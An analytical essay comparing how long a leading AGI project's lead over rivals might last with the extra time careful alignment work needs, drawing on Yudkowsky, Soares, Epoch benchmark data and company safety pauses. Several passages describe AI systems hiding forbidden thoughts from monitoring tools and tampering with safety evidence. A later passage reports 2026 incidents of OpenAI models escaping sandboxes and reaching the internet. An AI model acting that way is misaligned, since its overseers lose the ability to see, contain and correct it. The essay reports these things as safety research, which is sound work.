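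He estimated that a rival with the leaked ideas would need only 10 per cent of the leader's labour. As an invented example, if the leader had put in 500 person-years, the rival would need 50. A team of 50 could do that in a year and a team of 200 in three months, if they could divide the work perfectly. But the rival saves work both because it already knows the ideas and because it doesn't try to make its AGI alignable, so a second careful project with the same leaked ideas would need more than 10 per cent.

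The last route is the spread of AGI to weaker and weaker actors as computers get cheaper. Yudkowsky added a preface to the chat after Andrew Critch, another researcher, reminded him that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. He wrote in it that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world, and that he was pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread further.

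The number of projects with AGI affects the chance that all of them use it with restraint. Suppose each project has a 90 per cent chance of restraint and decides independently. In the invented timeline of Alder, Birch and Cedar, the chance that all three show restraint is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. With twenty-three projects, it is 0.9²³, or about 9 per cent. Real projects would not decide independently, because they would react to one another. The result would probably be worse if they frightened one another, but it would be better if one persuaded the rest to hold back.

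How quickly others catch up depends on how the leading project behaves. Soon after the chat came out, a reader wrote up Yudkowsky's views as a list of claims, and Rob Bensinger suggested clearer wording for several of them. Bensinger's version says to expect other projects to work out independently how to build AGI "shortly after you do" only "by default", when the leading project lacks research closure and a large technical edge. Similarly, it says to expect that, without strong security and closure, somebody else with stolen or leaked code could end the world before a careful project had finished its alignment work. He also said that good security could gain a project a meaningful amount of time.

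Bensinger was clarifying what Yudkowsky meant and gave no estimate of his own. He didn't say how soon "shortly" is, or whether a project with a large technical edge but poor closure would do better than the default. But his wording shows that the figures depend on how projects behave and aren't fixed by the technology. The longer figures assume that the project or its rivals behave unusually well, and the rest describe what happens to a project that behaves roughly as the leading ones did in 2021.

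### Judgement or calculation

Yudkowsky presents the lengths of the lead and the window in the 2017 document and the 2021 conversations as his own expectations and gives no calculation for them. The year that a project must spend with an unalignable AGI is part of what he calls his "mainline-probability scenario", and he introduces the three months or two years in the chat as his reading of the situation. *AGI Ruin* gives no derivation for its two years either. None of these texts uses data on how far apart earlier projects had been, although Nick Bostrom had collected historical examples in a 2014 book.

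The three-month figure comes closest to having an argument behind it. If rivals see everything the leader learns until it becomes secretive, and they work as fast as it does, they will need about as long to do the remaining work as the leader needed. A leader that becomes secretive three months before it succeeds therefore gets a lead of about three months, and a two-year lead would take two years of secrecy. The lead doubles if rivals work at half the leader's speed, and shrinks if somebody leaks the results. Yudkowsky doesn't set out this argument and may never have thought of it in this form, but it fits his remarks about companies that become secretive in the "last months" and his wish that DeepMind would start keeping more of its research private long before AGI was near.

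The one-year figure for the next laboratory has less support. Yudkowsky names the laboratories and gives the order in which he expects them to arrive, but he doesn't explain why the gap should be a year rather than four months or three years. He would have had to estimate how much of DeepMind's work was unpublished, how many other groups could repeat it, and how much computing power they had. He considered some of these factors, and in 2017 he called DeepMind's unshared tools a real advantage, but he never combined them into an estimate.

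Yudkowsky asked for more than this from other people. Commenting on Christiano's essay, he objected that Christiano had started from an intuition that progress is smooth and then explained away the evidence against it. He contrasted this with his own 2013 report, where he had worked out what limit a historical observation placed on the relation between effort and results. He didn't do anything similar for the time between projects. He arguably didn't need to, since he expected a careful project to fail with any lead in his range. But the exact number matters a great deal to someone who thinks alignment would take one or two extra years.

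He may have had reasons he didn't share. When Ngo asked him how likely it was that some unexpected good news would save humanity, he said he didn't find numerical probabilities especially helpful and probably wouldn't publish one if he had it. When Ngo pressed him, he said only that it was less than 10 per cent. He also thought that anyone who really knew what kind of discovery would lead to AGI should tell very few people. A detailed estimate of how quickly a rival could build AGI would have to list what the rival still lacked, and he might well have considered such a list dangerous.

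His explanation of his 2008 mistake is a reason for caution about the later figures. He had worked out an interesting mechanism in detail and overlooked a duller one that took effect sooner. He told Ngo that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in similar ways. With leads, the interesting mechanisms are spies and leaked ideas, and the duller one might be the cost of chips. If only two or three companies could afford enough chips, the window might stay open longer than he expected, even if everybody knew how to build an AGI.

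## How long leads in technology and AI have lasted

Yudkowsky didn't derive his figures from past races, but some older races are easy to date, and since 2023 researchers have measured many leads in AI. Most of these leads last a few months, towards the short end of his range.

### Bombs and satellites

In his discussion of technology races in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether one machine intelligence could gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. According to the chapter summary in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a system that became strongly superintelligent months before any other might have enough time to deal with its potential rivals. Whether it would have those months depends on how far apart rival projects usually are.

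Three Cold War races have well-known dates.

| Technology | First success | Second success | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |

The two shorter lags fall inside Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years, and the longest is twice the upper end of that range. Bostrom thought that two projects were very unlikely to be close enough to go through a takeoff lasting days at the same time. If takeoff took decades, he expected several projects to go through it together.

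The Soviet lag behind the United States on the hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as one. The device the Soviet Union tested in 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and its design could not be made much more powerful. The United States tested a two-stage bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union first tested one on 22 November 1955, so the lag was three years if only two-stage bombs count. Judging whether a rival has matched a leading AI likewise requires deciding what counts as a match.

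The historian Richard Rhodes estimated that details stolen by spies probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb project by two years, according to Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023). The most useful details concerned the implosion mechanism and reactor poisoning, a process that can stop a reactor's chain reaction. If Rhodes is right, the Soviet Union would have needed about six years to catch up with the United States without the stolen details. The Americans tailed Robert Oppenheimer and other leading scientists but failed to notice how much spying was going on.

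Atomic bombs spread much more slowly than Yudkowsky expected AGI to spread. Britain tested its first in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By the end of 1964, more than nineteen years after the American test, only four other countries had tested one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the first can. The difference is partly because a country with the design for a bomb still has to produce uranium or plutonium in large plants, whereas someone with a copy of an AGI needs only enough computers to run it.

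### Who has had the best AI model

In AI, the closest equivalent is the race between companies to offer the best general model. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated how long each leading model had stayed ahead. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

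Epoch went through 168 models in order of release, picked out each one that scored higher than every earlier model, and counted the days until the next such model came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, seventeen models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

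Seven weeks is too short an estimate of a company's lead, because Epoch measured how long each model led, and some companies overtook their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 displaced it. Epoch's scores and release dates give a rough measure of the lead between companies. The table shows, for nine of the leading models, how long another company took to release one that scored at least as high.

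| Model | Release date | First match from another company | Release date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 29 February 2024 | 352 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 84 days |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
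| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 98 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 84 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 23 days |
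| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 56 days |

Without GPT-4, the median delay is 84 days. That is close to the three months Yudkowsky gave for a leader that publishes until the end, although these companies were selling their models, not hiding them. GPT-4's lead was thirteen days short of the one-year minimum he set in 2017. None of the nine leads came near the two years he called adequate.

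A company can stay in front for much longer than the lead it gets from any one model. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI held the top place from 16 April to 18 November 2025, about seven months. But Grok 4 equalled o3 after twelve weeks, and OpenAI was still ahead then only because it had released o3-pro in the meantime. If OpenAI had stopped at o3 to work on safety, its lead would have lasted twelve weeks.

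The delays are approximate. Epoch counts any difference in score, however small, as a change at the top, and says that several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences. In July 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was still in front with 161.3, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 161.0 within seven weeks of its release, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch also revises old scores as it adds benchmarks, so the order of two close models can change. Its index doesn't cover models from before 2023, and some of those may have had long leads, though Epoch thinks this unlikely.

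### How far behind the open models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it afterwards. The time an open model takes to match a closed one is therefore a better measure of how quickly a capability spreads to many actors than of how close the leader's nearest rival is. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January.

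For each day of that period, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap was the time since that date. Epoch had previously found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so by its measure the gap had widened slightly. With a stricter test, in which an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up, the average gap for the new period rose to six months.

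*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found a narrowing gap between open and closed models on cyberattacks alone. AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

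AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where an attacker has to get through 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best at the time. AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It has less confidence in the network result because it had fewer such tests and nobody was defending the network.

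The open models were also cheaper. One long run on the network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. Yudkowsky expected AGI to reach weaker and weaker actors, and lower prices give access to people who could not have paid for the closed model.

AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had observed. The delay after such a jump could be much longer than the average of four to seven months. An unusual model can stay ahead for a year, as GPT-4 did, while others lead for weeks.

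Comparisons between countries give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks that the developers could not have trained on.

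Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied mostly on evidence from Arena, a company that ranks models. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). In Arena's general text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, which was then seven weeks old.

According to The Decoder, however, when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together on cyberattacks, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin but did better than any earlier open model. CAISI warned that its cyber estimate for Kimi K3 was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than its estimates for other models.

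So in the same month, an observer could have put the leading Chinese model level with American ones, seven weeks behind or far behind, depending on the test. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. Cyberattack tests are probably a better measure of dangerous capability than rankings of chat or web design, but they cover only one kind of danger.

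### How fast catching up gets cheaper

These gaps are measured in calendar months and don't show how many groups could afford to close them. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), MIRI's technical governance team examined how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls after somebody first builds one.

The study used estimates of training compute from Epoch and scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into an index. For each level of ability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far, and the slope gave the rate of improvement. With one way of averaging the slopes, the required compute fell by a factor of about 60 a year, halving every two months. With the median slope, it fell by a factor of 16 a year, halving every 2.9 months.

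Earlier research on data from 2012 to 2023 found progress of about threefold a year. That research covered only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, while MIRI's figures include the later stages. Epoch AI also estimates that progress in the first stage is severalfold a year.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a rival with only 1/k of the leader's compute has to wait

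log k ÷ log r

years before it can train a model as good as the leader's. The table applies this to rivals with a tenth and a hundredth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a hundredth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 20 times | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

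The study's author expected the compute needed for a given result to fall about 20-fold over the next year. At that rate, a group with a four-hundredth of the leader's compute could match it after two years. Yudkowsky's guess that AGI would start to reach hobbyists and spy agencies by then is plausible at MIRI's rates. At the older rate of threefold a year, a group would still need a ninth of the leader's compute after two years, so hobbyists would have to wait much longer than he guessed.

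There are good reasons not to rely on any of these rates. The author estimated 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200, and called the work a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. The rates for individual levels of ability ran from about 2 times a year to nearly 30,000. Newer models' test scores may also overstate their ability, because developers have had longer to train for the tests. A small developer can also train its model partly on a larger model's output, a method called distillation. This works only while outsiders have access to the larger model, so a project that kept its AGI to itself would be harder to follow cheaply.

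### From released models to an AGI project

All these figures compare models that companies have released or announced, but a company may have a better model that it has not announced. Epoch says leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before the public could use it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

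By Epoch's dates, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Its lead over Grok 4 was 84 days counted from the release and 201 days counted from the announcement. The released version may have been better than the announced one, so 201 days is probably too many. Grok 4 must also have existed for some time before its release. Counting the time before release lengthens a lead only if the leader holds its models back for longer than its rivals do.

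An AGI might also change the speed of the race, since the leader could have it do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop like I. J. Good's that runs on software alone. If the loop is strong enough, the supply of chips no longer limits how fast AI improves. Epoch AI suggests that this depends largely on whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. If researchers can only test an idea by training a large model, computing power still limits their progress.

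People often assume that such a loop would lengthen the lead, but in the simplest case it doesn't. Suppose that a rival is three months behind when the leader automates its research and starts to work ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, three months later, the leader has made thirty months of ordinary progress. The rival then works ten times as fast too, and covers the thirty months in three. In general, with a lead of L months and research that runs m times as fast, the gap in ability is

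m × L

months of ordinary progress, while the lead on the calendar is still L.

The larger gap helps a leader that is willing to use its AGI immediately. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the leader holds back, so the rival still needs only three months to catch up. The lead grows only if the rival's research speeds up by less, perhaps because the rival has fewer chips to run its AI researchers.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes a short lead in a world with automated research. In the autumn of 2027, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is about two months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. This is less than the low end of Yudkowsky's range and somewhat less than the median delay between companies on Epoch's scores. If research ran ten times as fast as usual, two months would be worth twenty months of ordinary progress, so OpenBrain could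 be far ahead in ability but have very little time before DeepCent reached the same level.

DeepCent's position depends partly on theft, since Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. None of the measured AI leads involves a known theft of a leading model, so we can't use them to estimate how much time a theft would save. Rhodes credits spying with saving the Soviet bomb project two years, but the spies passed on details that others still had to turn into a working weapon. A stolen AI model already works, so a leader that has paused to make its AGI safe loses its whole lead on the day the AGI is stolen.

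## The extra time that a careful project needs

Even a three-month lead would be enough if a careful project could finish its alignment work in six weeks. Yudkowsky thought the work would take much longer and gave his reasons on Arbital on 22 February 2017.

Yudkowsky imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on it. The other hurries where it can, but is careful enough to have more than a 25 per cent chance of success. He claimed on Arbital that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50 per cent more serial time, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time, which extra staff can't shorten when each step has to wait for the one before.

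A 25 per cent chance of success is a low standard for something that could kill everyone. A project that wanted to be 90 per cent sure would presumably need even longer. The claim is about the usual case, so one lucky project wouldn't refute it.

### Rockets, secure software and surgery

Yudkowsky was writing for people who accepted that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, but who doubted that giving it the right one would take much longer. He thought they were forgetting how ordinary engineering projects go. In his experience, a project normally takes at least 50 per cent longer if its product must be safe, work first time in conditions that nobody can test in advance, withstand strong forces, never fail catastrophically, hold up when something searches hard for unusual ways through it, or match complicated wishes. An AGI has to meet all of these demands. Yudkowsky says that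 a project facing two or more of them would need extraordinary luck to get by with less than 50 per cent extra time. Two separate increases of 50 per cent would make the project take 2.25 times as long, but he doesn't multiply them, and the demands overlap.

His examples include space probes, which engineers test exhaustively because they can't correct them after launch. For some projects, NASA wrote almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line, with several reviews and formal approval of each part. OpenBSD, a project to write a secure operating system, had to keep its code base smaller than those of the larger Linux projects, and he guessed that approving each element made the work take much more than 50 per cent longer. He thought surgery on a person takes at least 50 per cent longer than surgery on a large plant would if the surgeon were allowed to kill one plant in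 ten.

These comparisons support the claim less firmly than he suggests. He gives no schedules for them, and he qualifies several with "probably". NASA's hundredfold figure measures cost, and reviewers working in parallel may add a lot to the cost without lengthening the project as much.

The extra time also depends on which rival the careful project is compared with. Yudkowsky remarks that rockets would be far cheaper if it didn't matter whether they exploded. But nobody can sell an exploding rocket, so even a careless rocket company does most of the work of preventing explosions. An AI company that made no effort to make its AI obedient would have difficulty selling it, too. A careful project may therefore need less extra time compared with a real rival than compared with Yudkowsky's imaginary one. It would still need some, because the rival only has to make its AI behave well in the situations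 its customers meet, while the careful project has to prepare for the first time the AI is powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

Yudkowsky's other argument is that people underestimate how long projects take. He recalled an experiment in which students predicted when they would finish their work. Their best-case predictions were indistinguishable from their average-case ones, and they actually finished slightly later than their worst-case predictions. AI researchers have also underestimated their work, and once gave the problem of computer vision to two undergraduates for a summer. This argument doesn't depend on a comparison with rockets, but it also applies to the careless project. It supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only if the careful project has more work of the kind that overruns, which seems likely because much of its work is new.

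He also described what the careful project would spend its time on. It would build extra parts for monitoring, perhaps including a separate AI trained on different data to inspect the main one. It could not rent computers from Amazon, because it wouldn't trust Amazon with its code. Before the AI did anything important, somebody would ask it what it expected to happen next, while other programmers slowed it down to read its internal reasoning. The team would let the AI improve only small parts of itself, and would have to write by hand what a careless team's AI would produce for them. When something strange happened, the team would stop and find out why, where a careless team would try patches until the system ran again.

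Many of these precautions would turn out to be unnecessary, but the team could not know which. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, probably far longer than their builders needed, because the builders didn't know how to build one that would only just stand. Yudkowsky expected anyone who aligned an AGI without understanding it deeply to overbuild in the same way. He thought 50 per cent extra time was a conservative estimate, and said that an experienced software manager would doubt that a careful project could take only 1.5 times as long.

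### When a lead is too short

Call the leading project's lead L. Let T be the time a corner-cutting project needs from start to finish, and D the extra time a careful one needs. If the leader is careful and a careless rival follows the same path L behind it, the leader finishes after T + D and the rival after L + T. The leader finishes first only if

L > D, where D ≥ min(0.5 × T, 2 years)

A participant in the 2021 group chat proposed this comparison, with a minimum value for the extra time. The table compares three leads with that minimum.

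| Careless project's time (T) | Least extra time (D) | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 6 months | At least 3 months short | Up to 6 months to spare | Up to 18 months to spare |
| 3 years | 18 months | At least 15 months short | At least 6 months short | Up to 6 months to spare |
| 6 years | 2 years | At least 21 months short | At least 12 months short | Nothing to spare |

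A lead that fails the condition is too short, but because D is a minimum, a lead that meets it may also be too short. If a careful project took twice as long as a careless one, the leader in the second row would need a lead of more than three years, so even a two-year lead would be too short.

A three-month lead is enough only if T, the time the careless project needs, is less than six months. Whether that is realistic depends on when T begins, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify. If it begins when a company starts working towards AGI, T is probably more than four years, and the minimum for D, the careful project's extra time, is two years. If it begins when a company that already has good models starts on the next one, T might be six months and the minimum for D only three. The first reading fits Yudkowsky's page better because he was writing about whole development paths. But a rival that follows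 closely has usually done most of the same work already, and the careful project may also have already used some of its extra time.

The two-year limit on Arbital is the same length as the lead that Yudkowsky called adequate nine months later, but he doesn't connect them in either text and probably didn't derive one from the other. The limit more likely served to make his claim easier to accept. Somebody who thought that AGI would take twenty years could agree to two extra years without having to agree to ten. A lead of exactly two years also wouldn't be adequate by this condition when T is four years or more, because the extra work would then take at least two years.

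The context added to Soares's list of difficulties in 2022 comes closest to linking the extra time to the lead. It explains that alignment adds significant development time, then says that a careful group needs more than a year of lead, but it gives no calculation connecting the two.

### A year with an AGI that nobody should run at full power

Yudkowsky predicted in *Six Dimensions* that a project would have a dangerous AGI for at least a year before being able to align it. This changes the first row of the table. A careless project with the same ideas could run such a system at full power, so it would have finished by the start of that year. The careful project needs at least a year longer, however short T is, so a one-year lead is no longer enough in any row.

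The year may be part of the two years given on Arbital rather than an addition to them, but it is the most dangerous part. A project whose design doesn't work yet risks losing only its ideas to a thief, whereas during this year it has code that could destroy the world as soon as somebody changed it. The project needs a lead of more than a year and security that holds for the whole year.

Yudkowsky's estimate assumes that capability comes well before control. If a project learned to align its system while building it, there might be no year between the two. MIRI's 2017 fundraising appeal recommended something close to this, asking developers to choose designs they could understand and to make only changes that left them able to explain what problem each part of the system was solving. That would move much of the extra time to before the AGI existed, when a theft would do less harm, though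 the project would still have to be far enough ahead to take that time.

### Problems that could cost a leader months

Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* lists seventeen groups of problems, any of which might force a team to redesign or retrain a large part of its system. For example, the team in his story wants alarms that go off when the AI has a forbidden kind of thought. The team may find that such thoughts arise from many scattered parts of the system, or that the AI's internal language changes faster than the monitoring tools can follow. The programmers would then have to rebuild much of the system before they could install an alarm.

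Trying to keep the AI from thinking about a subject may also go wrong. If the programmers stop it from thinking about how to deceive people, it may lose the ability to ask clarifying questions. Soares also imagines an AI that stops thinking altogether when forbidden to think hard about geopolitics, because one part of it had been managing a vital internal resource by having another part work on hypothetical geopolitical questions.

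A more general difficulty is that the parts of the system may depend on one another in ways nobody planned. For example, adding a simple alarm in one place might break something far away. After this has happened several times, the programmers might decide they can't safely continue until they separate the parts by hand or retrain the whole system so that its parts are easier to separate. Soares expected either to take many months.

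A project could be delayed even if only some of the problems on Soares's list occurred. Suppose that each of the seventeen groups of problems had a one-in-five chance of occurring and delayed the project by three months. A team's chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.8¹⁷, or about 2 per cent, and the average delay would be 17 × 0.2 × 3 = 10.2 months. Soares gives no such probabilities, and the groups aren't independent. A team whose system was very hard to understand would probably meet many of them together, but one thorough redesign might then solve several.

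He also explained why a team should not look for quicker repairs. Programmers often find it much easier to remove the symptoms of a fault than the fault itself. If a team keeps removing only the symptoms in an AGI, the alarms will eventually stop going off, but the AGI will be no safer. A feature that someone could add to a small copy of Twitter in an afternoon takes far longer to add to Twitter itself, and Soares expected a similar difference between solving an alignment problem in a small experiment and in a working AGI.

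The list is a set of stories, not evidence that any of the problems will occur. By the time it came out in 2022, Soares thought it was narrow and worried that readers would imagine an AI that was mostly easy to align apart from a few items on the list. He expected a team to be in trouble much earlier, when it had a huge collection of numbers it didn't understand and tools that occasionally showed some of the AI's simpler thoughts. Some of those thoughts might be about killing everyone, and the team would not know how to change them. If it trained the AI until the tools no longer showed such thoughts, the AI might just learn to think them in ways the tools couldn't detect. Nobody could then say how large D was, and the team might be as helpless after a two-year lead as it was at the start.

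### Work that more people can't speed up

In 2022 Soares used an invented example to explain why a larger effort might not speed up alignment much. In it, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on at the same time, so 180 people would finish that part in five years. The other 100 are made up of four pieces that each take 25 years and can't be split further. The whole job therefore takes at least 25 years, however many people join.

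In this example, a researcher whose work brings AGI closer does harm even if that work also helps with alignment. If AGI is 26 years away and the researcher brings it forward by two years, 24 years remain, which is one year too few. This is true even if the same research completes all 900 years of work that could have been divided among people.

Soares thought that many people could share most of the work of observing how AI systems behave, but not most of the work of finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He compared finding those concepts to Einstein's work on general relativity, and said that a field sometimes has to train a new generation on flawed concepts before somebody can replace them. He expected to have a handful of years at best after the first rudimentary AGI, which is far too short for a field to go through this process several times.

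The 25-year figure is invented, and Soares said his real view was more complicated. A few famous discoveries don't show that alignment needs a similar one. But if some alignment research does take decades, a project can't do it in a lead of one or two years. It can only finish what is left when its AGI arrives, so the more of the slow research others have done by then, the shorter the lead it needs.

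### AI that helps to align AI

One objection to all these estimates is that AI systems will be doing much of the alignment work by the time somebody has an AGI. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* makes the related point that institutions are more likely to have help from aligned or controllable AI if progress near AGI is slower. A leading project would have such help before anyone else.

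Automating research doesn't necessarily shorten the lead in calendar time, so a leader whose AI does alignment research ten times as fast as people do could fit thirty months of human work into a three-month lead.

How much this helps depends on the share of the work that still proceeds at human speed. If that share is s, and AI does the rest m times as fast, the extra time falls from D to

s × D + (1 − s) × D ÷ m

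If D is two years and AI speeds up the work tenfold, a project that can hand over all of the work to AI needs 2.4 months. If a quarter of the work proceeds at human speed, the project needs 7.8 months, six for that quarter and 1.8 for the rest, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below six. To finish within three months, the project would have to hand over about 97 per cent of the work.

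On Arbital, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a larger human share. In some designs, people have to approve every important step, and running the AI faster doesn't speed them up. Soares's argument about slow research also bears on the objection, though less strongly. He was replying to people who hoped for more researchers near the end, and a thousand copies of an AI are in some ways like more researchers. But an AI that thinks faster than a person could also shorten work that one mind has to do in sequence.

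The harder problem is that the project would have to trust a system it hasn't yet aligned. One problem on Soares's list is an AI that can repair itself only if the team lets it rewrite itself without restriction, too quickly or obscurely for anyone to review the changes. The team would have to spend time redesigning the AI before using its help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly warns that by the time AI can do the work of the company's research staff, AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind its safety judgements and also be good at deception. Anthropic therefore wants to take seriously the possibility that its AI has tampered with the evidence.

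AI can still help, because people can often check a proof or a program faster than they could write it, and they could set a less capable AI that they trust to watch a more capable one. Checking an argument that an AI is safe is much harder, because a good argument and a persuasive bad one may look alike. The two-year figure may well be too high for a project whose AI mostly does work that people can check, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider such work the easier part of alignment.

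### Pauses in 2026

Companies have already given up some time for safety, although much less than any of these estimates. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause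 over security concerns*, or about 13 per cent of the 84-day median delay between companies on Epoch's scores. If its rivals kept working, OpenAI could have taken about seven such pauses before a typical competitor caught up, which is far less than a year in total.

OpenAI spent those days on containment, which is easier than changing an AI's goals. Even so, it may not have finished. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, described further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

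OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the September pause had hurt the company competitively, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). They wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. If an eleven-day pause did enough harm to mention, a company would need a very strong reason to stop for a year.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a different kind of pause, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that delays a release gives up sales but can keep improving the model in private, so such a pause doesn't necessarily reduce its lead in capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that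 the company had several times given up a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He still thought that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he wanted it to go more slowly.

Anthropic's written commitments make a longer delay depend on its lead. In 2023 it promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because an executive saw no sense in binding the company while "competitors are blazing ahead".

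Since then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has contained a narrower promise. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy doesn't define how long a significant lead is. In the July version, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI has probably doubled the pace of progress.

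Anthropic's stated reason is close to Yudkowsky's third and fourth claims. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company had also never been bound as tightly as many people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change pointed out that earlier versions had allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even in cases the promise doesn't cover.

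Anthropic has promised to use its lead, L, for safety work if necessary, but it has not promised that L will be longer than D. With leads of about three months, it might find it hard to get clear evidence that no competitor was close. If a rival caught up after three months and the safety work needed twelve, Anthropic would be free to resume development with nine months of that work still to do.

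## From a short lead to the pivotal act

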